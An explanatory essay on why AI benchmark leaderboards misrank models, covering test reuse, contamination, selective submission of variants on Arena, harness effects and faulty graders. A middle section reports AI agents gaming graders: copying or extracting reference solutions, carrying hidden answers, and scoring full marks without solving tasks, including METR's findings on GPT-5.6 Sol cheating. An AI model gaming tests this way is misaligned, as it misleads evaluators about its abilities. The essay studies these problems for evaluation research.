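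Suppose the board shows 70% and the step is one point. Submissions that score 69%, 70.6% and 70.9% all get the reply "70%", so the competitor can't tell which was best. A submission that scores 71.4% changes the display to 71%.

If the Ladder's displayed score moves in one-point steps, it can rise at most about a hundred times, however many submissions arrive. An ordinary leaderboard with 10,000 items can return any of 10,001 scores for each submission. The Ladder therefore reveals far less about the hidden answers, so the random-answer attack has little information to combine.

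The algorithm guarantees that, with high probability, the displayed score stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far. The error is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the Ladder's error bound is about 12 points if we ignore constants, which is better than the 32 points from √(k/n) but still imprecise. The advantage grows with the number of submissions. At a million submissions, the Ladder's bound is only about 13 points, while √(k/n) exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n). This limit is lower than the Ladder's bound, so a better algorithm may be possible.

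The guarantee is possible because the Ladder doesn't score every submission. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can give even mildly reliable scores to more than about n² submissions when each may depend on earlier replies. Identifying the best submission, or ranking some of them, is easier. To rank several teams, the organiser can run a separate Ladder for each team or for each place on the board.

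Blum and Hardt also devised a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size by testing whether each improvement is larger than chance would explain. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions from the photo-quality competition through it, the leaderboards were almost the same as Kaggle's, so using it there would have made very little difference to honest competitors.

The Ladder is weaker against a competitor with several accounts, who gets several sets of replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that lets competitors overfit severely when the test set is small. The Ladder's guarantee also covers only errors caused by luck and reuse, so it can accurately display the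 best score on questions that measure the intended quality poorly.

### What language models change

In the successful cases, test sets were large, competitors mostly trained on the same data for a single task, and people could supply the right answers. Language-model benchmarks can still be large. MMLU, a popular one, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Hardt's essay identifies problems with the other conditions.

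Language models can attempt almost any task, so many benchmarks combine results from several tasks into one ranking. Hardt warns that adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the leaders. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place across three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then enter. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, which pushes A down to fourth there. A's average place becomes 2 and B takes the lead, still at 1.67, although neither model has changed. Averaging accuracy instead of places avoids this, but the benchmark's designers then have to decide how much a point on one task is worth compared with a point on another.

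Reliable answers are also becoming harder to get as models overtake the people who assess them. Using other models as judges introduces bias, including in their own favour. Statistical methods can correct some of this bias with a small number of human judgements, but Hardt says that when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

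The most direct threat to the order is that models no longer share the same training data. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, which outsiders can't inspect or control, so a worse model may rank higher because its training included more material like the test. The Ladder can't correct for this advantage, because a model can have it before its developer's first submission. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test.

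## How do developers' choices change which language model ranks first?

Developers differ in what they train a model on, how many versions they submit to a leaderboard, and which software they use to run the model during a test. Any of these choices can change the ranking if it raises one model's score more than another's. Some change scores by several times the gap between leading models.

### Practising for the test

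*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Developers often look for it by searching for matching text. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier research showing that paraphrased items escape such searches and that test material can also enter training data through datasets derived from a benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that benchmark, a popular set of 500 real programming problems, "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a different one.

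*Training on the test task* means training on material of the same kind as a benchmark's questions, without using the questions themselves. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a set of 1,535 training tasks for models that work through a computer's command line. The researchers compared these tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This check can find copied problems, but a model trained on the remaining tasks still practises the kind of work that Terminal-Bench, one of those benchmarks, tests.

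In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured how much such practice matters. They compare it to the altitude training that helped some runners at the 1968 Mexico City Olympics, and don't consider it cheating. They tested 56 base models (models not yet trained to be chat assistants) on MMLU and on GSM8K, a benchmark of multi-step mathematics problems. They compared models from before and after November 2023 because technical reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to the main training around then.

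Newer models might score higher simply because their developers used more computing power. To allow for this, the researchers fitted

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

where C is the computing power used in training, c is the point below which models only guess, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the lead of newer models at equal computing power. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

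The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training before testing them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

Two further experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues support the explanation that newer models led because they had more training for such tests, over the possibility that so much extra training had hidden real differences between the models. When the researchers gave the extra training only to a copy of each larger older model, the copies gained a lead over the originals similar to that of the newer models. The lead disappeared when they trained both the copies and the originals further.

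The other experiment used ARC and HellaSwag, which normally test which of several answers a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in that format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Memorised questions are an unlikely cause, since the questions were the same in both formats. The lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers switched it to the continuation format, so the newer models were mostly better at multiple choice and did not necessarily know more.

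Equal training also changed the order. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU (at most 16) and 7.7 on GSM8K (at most 21). Shuffling 56 models at random would move them by about 18.7 places on average, so the GSM8K ranking changed by about 40% as much as it would in a complete shuffle. Some of this movement probably came from models that had scored close to chance, whose original order was mostly luck. The averages also don't show how far the leading few moved. The change is clearer when model families are compared. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 outperformed Llama 2 and Pythia at any given amount of computing power, but afterwards none of the three families had an advantage.

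Whether the original scores were inflated depends on what people wanted them to measure. Practice at multiple-choice questions inflates MMLU scores as a measure of knowledge, whereas practice at mathematics may make the model more useful to someone who uses it without further training. The ranking after equal training is more useful to a company that plans to train the model further, as most users of base models do.

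### Submitting many variants

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. It ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million comparisons and found that some companies had tested many variants privately and published a score for only one. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

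To see how much this best-of-27 selection could add by luck alone, suppose that all the variants are equally good and that the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. The highest score is less than z standard errors above the true value only if all 27 scores are, which has a probability of

Φ(z)^27

where Φ(z) is the probability for a single score. This reaches one half at z = 1.95. The average of the highest score is slightly further out, at 2.00 standard errors above the true value. A developer who submits one variant gains nothing on average, so a model that is truly better by less than two standard errors would usually rank below the best of the 27.

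How large that gain is in Arena points depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, the company where many of them work. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high. On an Elo scale like Arena's, a 21-point lead means winning about 53% of votes.

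*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, which runs the site, argues that the two copies' scores differ by no more than statistical noise would explain. That is true, but this same noise is why choosing the highest-scoring of several variants raises the reported score. LMArena estimates that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes raise a score by about 11 points. The highest score among 50 equally good variants is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so this estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points for the best of 27. The two sides' evidence therefore suggests that luck adds roughly 10 to 20 points.

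Singh and colleagues got a much larger figure, which attracted more attention, by simulating variants that differed in true quality. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These cannot both come from the same simulation, since more variants should bring a larger gain. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because a gain of 50 points from 20 variants needs a standard deviation of about 27 points between their scores, well above the chance variation in either side's figures. Most of a gain that large would have to come from finding a variant that voters really prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit because, in its view, a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

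Voters' preferences may still differ from what the leaderboard's readers want to know. Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena from the one it released for download. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version separately. More votes on the first listing would not have corrected this mismatch, because voters were judging a different version from the one readers could download.

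More votes do reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck. If Arena pools a variant's old and new votes, then roughly

remaining inflation = original inflation × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

An excess of 21 points after 1,000 votes would shrink to 7 after another 2,000 votes. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, was last updated in April 2026. It lets developers test several variants, and Arena marks the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until they have "enough fresh votes". A score that a company quotes at launch can still contain most of the excess.

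Singh and colleagues say that LMArena told only a few favoured companies about private testing. LMArena replies that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Even if access was equal, some developers tested more variants than others, and the ranking depends on how many each one tested.

Developers can also use Arena's data to train models for Arena's test task. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

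### The software around the model

A *harness* is the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools and memory during a test and collects its answers. It does little on a multiple-choice test. But when a model has to take many actions in a row, the harness also determines what the model can remember from earlier steps, and a poor harness can make a capable model fail.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games with no instructions, is an extreme case. A model has to work out each game's rules and goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score in September 2026 of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the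 model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The harness changed the score by 45 points at high effort and by more than 80 at low effort. With the adapter, even the version with no reasoning effort beat the best result under the Standard harness by 34 points.

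OpenAI had explained the mechanism two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

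OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its products do. ARC Prize regards the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies, and the adapter as a measure of how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Someone choosing between finished products has good reason to prefer OpenAI's approach, provided every competitor gets a harness that suits its model.

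Comparing scores across the two approaches is misleading. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, many people compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness, and admits that the outlet had printed the comparison itself. With the Standard harness for both, GPT-6 Astra still ranks first, but the gap is 55 percentage points instead of 92.

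Developers' choices can reverse a ranking much more easily when the leading models have similar scores. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks independently, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Chen's *State of Benchmarks* lists three later models at 80.9%, 80.0% and 78.0% on the same benchmark. An 11-point shift is about twelve times the gap between the first two and nearly four times the gap between the first and third. The benchmark has 500 problems, so the standard error of a score near 80% is about 1.8 points, and chance alone could also have decided the order.

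These shifts are most likely to change the ranking when each developer reports a score from its own harness. Epoch AI says that harnesses matter more for weaker models, so a better shared harness may narrow the gaps between models without changing their order. It recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and testing leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. It warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning the harness to the benchmark.

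Many companies offer to run models that anyone can download, and a model's score can also depend on which company runs it. Epoch AI found that some of these companies returned empty answers, cut answers short or refused requests when busy. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI's charts show that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on a science test through some companies and below 40% through others. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it doesn't normally do for its published scores. A tester who used one of the unreliable services would rank GLM-4.6 far too low.

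### Why a fixed public test invites specialisation

A developer who knows which tasks a benchmark contains has a reason to concentrate on them, even if no questions leak. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses this as a game between a benchmark's organiser and one developer. The organiser announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score, the developer builds a model to maximise its expected score, and the organiser then runs the test. Society values performance on many tasks, and neither player knows all of them.

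Suppose a developer has nine months to divide between programming, translation and medical questions, which are equally important, and performance on each is the square root of the months spent on it. Spending all nine months on programming gives a performance of 3 there and 0 on the other two, an average of 1. Spending three months on each gives about 1.73 on all of them. If the benchmark tests only programming, the specialised model wins by 3 to 1.73, even if the questions are completely new. The developer therefore has an incentive to specialise, although the broader model is more useful overall.

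Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed public set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome for society if the organiser doesn't know every task that matters. They construct a case in which a developer does best by neglecting an important task outside the test. The proof doesn't show that every public benchmark causes such neglect. For example, the loss from testing only programming would be small if getting better at programming also improved a model's medical answers enough.

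The organiser could instead keep its tasks private and test one at random. A developer who thinks all three subjects are equally likely would then expect a score of 1 from the specialised model and 1.73 from the broader one, so it would do better by training broadly. This holds even if the organiser has no medical questions, as long as the developer believes it might. Secrecy is essential because a developer who knew the test covered only programming and translation would ignore medicine, even if the organiser chose between the two at random.

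The benefit therefore depends on the developer's beliefs. Under this scheme, the loss to society compared with the best possible model is at most

4B × TV

where B is the largest difference that two possible models can have on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each task's real importance and the probability that the developer assigns to it. If the beliefs match real importance exactly, TV is 0 and the developer builds the model that is best for society. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the formula guarantees nothing once TV reaches one quarter.

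### What private tasks cost

A model's score on a single random task is very noisy. If its results vary across tasks with a standard deviation of σ, averaging k random tasks from a much larger pool gives a standard error of about σ/√k. With σ at 20 points, the standard error is 20 points for one task, 4 for 25 tasks, and 2 for 100. Separating leaders one or two points apart would take many tasks, even if all models faced the same ones.

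Using more tasks reveals more about the test. In the repeated version of the game, the developer sees which tasks the organiser used in each round and gradually learns what to expect. Suppose there are N possible tasks, the developer has seen m, and its initial beliefs matched their real importance. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is then at most

4B × m / (m + N)

With 400 possible tasks and ten revealed in each round, this limit exceeds B after 14 rounds, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The actual loss may grow more slowly, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

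Replacing questions with new ones of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, because the developer is learning the mix of tasks, not the individual questions. Truong and colleagues propose that the organiser keep correcting the mix, for example by adding tasks where users report failures that the benchmark missed. They simulated the game over 200 rounds with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the organiser revealed more tasks per round. With corrections, the loss rose and then declined. The simulation used real models' answers to determine which skills each task requires, but the developer and the organiser behaved as the theory assumes.

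Truong and colleagues also give a formula for the number of tasks to reveal in each round:

k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ)

where ρ is the share of the task mix that the organiser replaces in each round. It minimises the sum of the score's variance and the long-run limit on the loss from leakage, without the factor 4B. With 400 possible tasks, ρ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, it recommends about one task per round. The standard error would then be about 20 points, so a leaderboard run this way could not tell close competitors apart. The recommendation is so low because the formula gives variance and leakage equal weight, and an organiser who cares about the order of the leaders would have to give variance much more.

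Finding new tasks is also slow. Truong and colleagues mention that HELM, a large benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year. They also acknowledge that private tests are harder for outsiders to check.

Their game has only one developer, so it doesn't show how leakage affects the order of competitors. On Arena, some developers could learn about the test faster than others. Developers who submit private variants receive users' prompts as well as scores. Singh and colleagues report that going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data through comparisons involving their models, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%.

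## What happens to a ranking when systems exploit the scoring?

Many newer benchmarks test *agents*, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. A program then checks whether the agent has done the task. An agent can sometimes exploit this grader's mistakes to score points, which is an example of the adversarial failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

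### Two kinds of grading error

Each SWE-bench Verified task gives the agent a problem report from a real software project and a copy of the code. The agent changes the code without seeing the tests. The grader runs the tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix, along with older tests that check whether everything else still works. The agent gets credit only if all the tests pass.

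A test-based grader can give credit for work the agent didn't do. The tests may check so little that an incomplete fix passes, or the agent may find a copy of the reference solution. If the agent can change the files or programs that the grader relies on, it may be able to pass without a solution.

The same grader can also mark correct work as wrong. A test may require a particular function name or a feature that isn't in the task description. Sometimes the test software is faulty and fails every solution.

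Let q be the share of tasks that a system really solves, r the share of its correct solutions that the grader rejects, and a the share of its unsolved tasks that still earn credit. Then

score = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a

If r and a are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, the order stays correct but the gaps shrink. With r and a both at 10%, a real lead of 10 points becomes a lead of 8.

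A benchmark can rank two systems in the wrong order when the grader rejects a larger share of one system's correct solutions or gives one system credit for a larger share of the tasks it failed to solve. Suppose system A solves 70% of the tasks and system B solves 66%, and the grader rejects 10% of each system's correct solutions. If A gets credit for 5% of its unsolved tasks and B for 20%, A scores 64.5% and B scores 66.2%.

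### Full marks for no work

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that they had built an agent to exploit the graders of eight well-known agent benchmarks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the agent scored 100% on six benchmarks (one of these figures is rounded), about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving a single task. The researchers blame a general failure to isolate the tested agent from the software that scored it.

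The audit proves that a system can score very high on these benchmarks without the ability they are meant to measure. Because the researchers designed their agent to look for loopholes, the audit doesn't establish that the models on the leaderboards earned their scores this way. If none of them used the loopholes, the published order could still be right.

Some ranked systems have exploited the scoring. The team that runs Terminal-Bench removed one developer's agent from the leaderboard after finding that it carried a hidden copy of the solutions. The team also changed another agent's score to zero on the attempts where it had downloaded solutions from the internet.

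A model can also find a loophole that its developer didn't intend it to use. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run in which one of the company's models jumped by 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro. This benchmark has 731 public tasks and is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The model's new score of about 64% would have put it first, ahead of much larger models. It had learned to recover the reference solutions from project history left in the test environment. Poolside became suspicious because the model had not improved on other benchmarks.

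*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that another model copied reference solutions from the internet on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it passed. When the researchers blocked access to the site it had copied from, the model still passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 had accounted for 15.6 points of its score.

Competing models can gain very different amounts from such leaks. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and ranks its own models on these benchmarks, reran three models with the known leaks closed. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point, Claude Opus 4.8 Max lost 14.1, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 lost 20.7. Composer 2.5 would therefore have fallen behind Opus 4.6 if its original lead had been less than about 20 points. On a second benchmark, Opus 4.8 Max lost more than Composer 2.5, so the model that gains most can differ between benchmarks.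 The stricter set-up may also have removed some legitimate help, and Cursor treats the drops only as an approximation of how much the leaks raised scores.

### One model, three time horizons

Testers who detect an exploit still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it.

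Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR estimates how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which it reaches 50%. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond the tasks it tested.

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

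| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, but METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer places GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both if their horizons stayed the same. But a fair ranking would have to apply the new rule to every model, so their horizons might rise too.

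The rule for scoring cheated tasks can decide which system ranks first. Suppose that on 100 tasks, system A solves 60 honestly and fails 40, while system B solves 50 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. If cheated tasks count as solved, B leads by 80 to 60. If they count as failures, A leads by 60 to 50.

| Treatment of cheating | A's score | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| counted as failure | 60% | 50% | A |
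| left out | 60% | 71% | B |
| counted as success | 60% | 80% | B |

B is more capable than A if it could have solved more than 10 of the 30 tasks without exploiting the scoring, but the test results don't show whether it could. Leaving the 30 tasks out still means assuming that B would have done as well on them as on the rest. In METR's case, it also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

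Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know how much work a model will complete within the rules. It can mislead someone who wants to know the most the model could do, since the model may cheat on a task it is able to solve. The rule also covers only the cheating that testers detect. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so different wording could also change the ranking.

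METR instead judged the model's ability from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Based on this evidence, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing systems at software and research tasks.

### When correct work fails

OpenAI examined the opposite grading error, in which tests reject correct code, in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention.

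The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, which are more likely than the rest to have faulty tests. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, so the audit shows only that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) have tests that can reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, no system could honestly score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

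Systems can exceed that ceiling, because a faulty test rejects only some correct solutions. A system can still pass if it happens to choose the function name that the test requires, or if it saw the original fix during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software release that had introduced it.

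Very high scores may therefore partly reflect exposure to the expected answers. Suppose system A solves 90% of the 418 problems without known faults and also passes 31 of the 82 faulty ones because it saw the fixes in training. System B is better at programming and solves 94% of the 418, but its correct solutions to the faulty problems all fail. A would score about 81% overall and B about 79%.

| System | Passes on 418 other problems | Passes on 82 faulty problems | Score |
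|---|---|---|---|
| A | 376 | 31 | 81.4% |
| B | 393 | 0 | 78.6% |

If both systems had seen the same fixes, B would stay ahead.

OpenAI responded to this audit by recommending SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later it retracted that advice after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. Of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4% of the full benchmark), while a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%).

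The best published score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, or 587 tasks, which is more than the number of sound tasks on either count. Even if that system solved every sound task, it must have passed at least 56 broken ones by the AI agents' count, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little, about 30 by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. Even if the system passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', such as overly strict tests and misleading instructions. It may have guessed what the tests checked for, inferred it from the surrounding code, remembered the fix or copied it. The score alone doesn't show which.

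### When wrong work passes

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how far weak tests had distorted the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. They used a language model to write tests for parts of the code that the original tests had missed. They then had it write plausible but wrong fixes, and added tests to catch any that still passed. Of 11,041 previously passing solutions from the top 30 agents, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests.

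| Agent | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 | 5 |
| live-SWE-agent | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 | 1 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3 | 8 |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4 | 3 |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5 | 6 |

TRAE had led live-SWE-agent by 1.4 points, but it lost 4.6 points more than live-SWE-agent did and fell behind it. All 30 agents changed rank, although the rank correlation between the two orders was still 0.82. Many of these changes were among agents with very similar scores. On 500 tasks, the standard error of a score near 64% is about 2.1 points, so chance could account for some of the changes.

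Some of the new tests were also flawed. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 where the new tests required solutions to match details of the reference fix, and corrected those tests. Excluding these tasks instead gave a rank correlation of 0.86. The method also applies new tests only to solutions that passed the original ones, so it can't restore credit for correct solutions that the original tests rejected.

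Other estimates of the problem are lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier studies, which found that 7.8% and 12.75% of the solutions they examined had passed despite being wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the program that reads the results, which changed 11 of 45 places on the same leaderboard.

A benchmark can have many faulty tasks and still rank systems well. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, about the same share as in SWE-Bench Pro. After repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings of 19 agents had a rank correlation of 0.958, so the faults had mainly affected the scores rather than the ranking. This result isn't exactly comparable with that of Yu and colleagues, because the top 30 entries on a crowded leaderboard are easier to reorder than agents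 with widely spaced scores.

### Repairing a benchmark

Buchanan and colleagues' result is the best argument for continuing to use faulty benchmarks to compare systems with clearly different scores. Another is that people can repair them. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and removed 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on this, or about 33 minutes per original task. The team accepted a rewritten instruction only after a second engineer, who had not seen the original task, solved the task from the new text alone. The new version also blocks internet access during the task and grades each solution on a fresh copy of the software, outside the environment the agent used.

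Of the 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested, the best now solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks and the worst solves 87.2%. The top two, at 99.4% and 99.1%, are too close to rank, but the benchmark still separates both from the weakest systems. It can help someone decide whether a cheaper model is good enough, even though it no longer identifies the best one.

The order also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. On the full set, Gemini 3.8 Flash leads Claude Sonnet 5 by 94.9% to 93.2%. On 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues publish separately as a harder set, Sonnet 5 leads by 88.2% to 58.8%, a gap unlikely to be due to luck.

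Repair did not remove every loophole. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that wrong solutions pass on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark, compared with 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1. Like the Berkeley audit, it shows that a system could submit such solutions but doesn't establish how often ranked systems do.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

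Leaderboard readers usually can't tell how many of these problems affect the scores they see. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume, what the organisers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also publish a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

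In the earlier example, A led B by 81.4% to 78.6% on all 500 problems, but the second score would have shown B ahead by 94% to 90% on the 418 without known faults. Outsiders can't yet calculate this score for real systems from OpenAI's audits because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task. Verdicts that others can check also matter because OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, and The Decoder suggests that it may have a strategic interest in retiring one that makes its rivals look better.

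Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test and its predecessor 68.5%, but did not disclose what the test contained or how anyone had checked it.

Terminal-Bench already requires part of such a trail. Developers must submit a full record of every successful attempt, and an AI judge searches these records for exploits. An exploited task scores zero, though developers can challenge the verdict. Stating how exploited tasks are scored matters as much as publishing the records, because METR derived three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same attempts.

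An audit trail makes exploits easier to find but doesn't prevent them. It also conflicts with the secrecy that Truong and colleagues recommend, since developers can train on detailed records of tasks and solutions. An organiser with private tasks could instead let an independent auditor inspect the records and publish only the results, though readers would have to trust the auditor.

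## Which comparisons with other tests can reveal a failed ranking?

Most leaderboard readers can't examine a benchmark's records or grader, but they can compare its ranking with other measurements, such as the same models' scores on new questions. If the two disagree, someone still has to find out which is wrong. The five comparisons below detect different faults, so a ranking can pass one and fail another.

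### Is the order larger than the noise?

The first check is whether a repeat of the test would give the same order. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between systems:

reliability = Var(lasting differences) / (Var(lasting differences) + Var(noise))

Noise here means only what can change the order of the systems, so a harder set of tasks that lowers every score equally doesn't count. A sound ranking should have a reliability close to 1. If the lasting differences and the noise both follow normal distributions, the arcsine formula that linked a reward model's accuracy to the real share of its gains also applies. A test with a reliability of 0.5 then ranks 75% of pairs in the order of their lasting differences, and one with 0.9 ranks 90% that way.

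What counts as noise depends on what people want to rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 task attempts by 54 models with 13 harnesses on nine agent benchmarks. If a model works well with the tested harness, that advantage is part of the quality for a buyer who will use the two together. It is noise for someone comparing the models alone, because another harness might favour another model.

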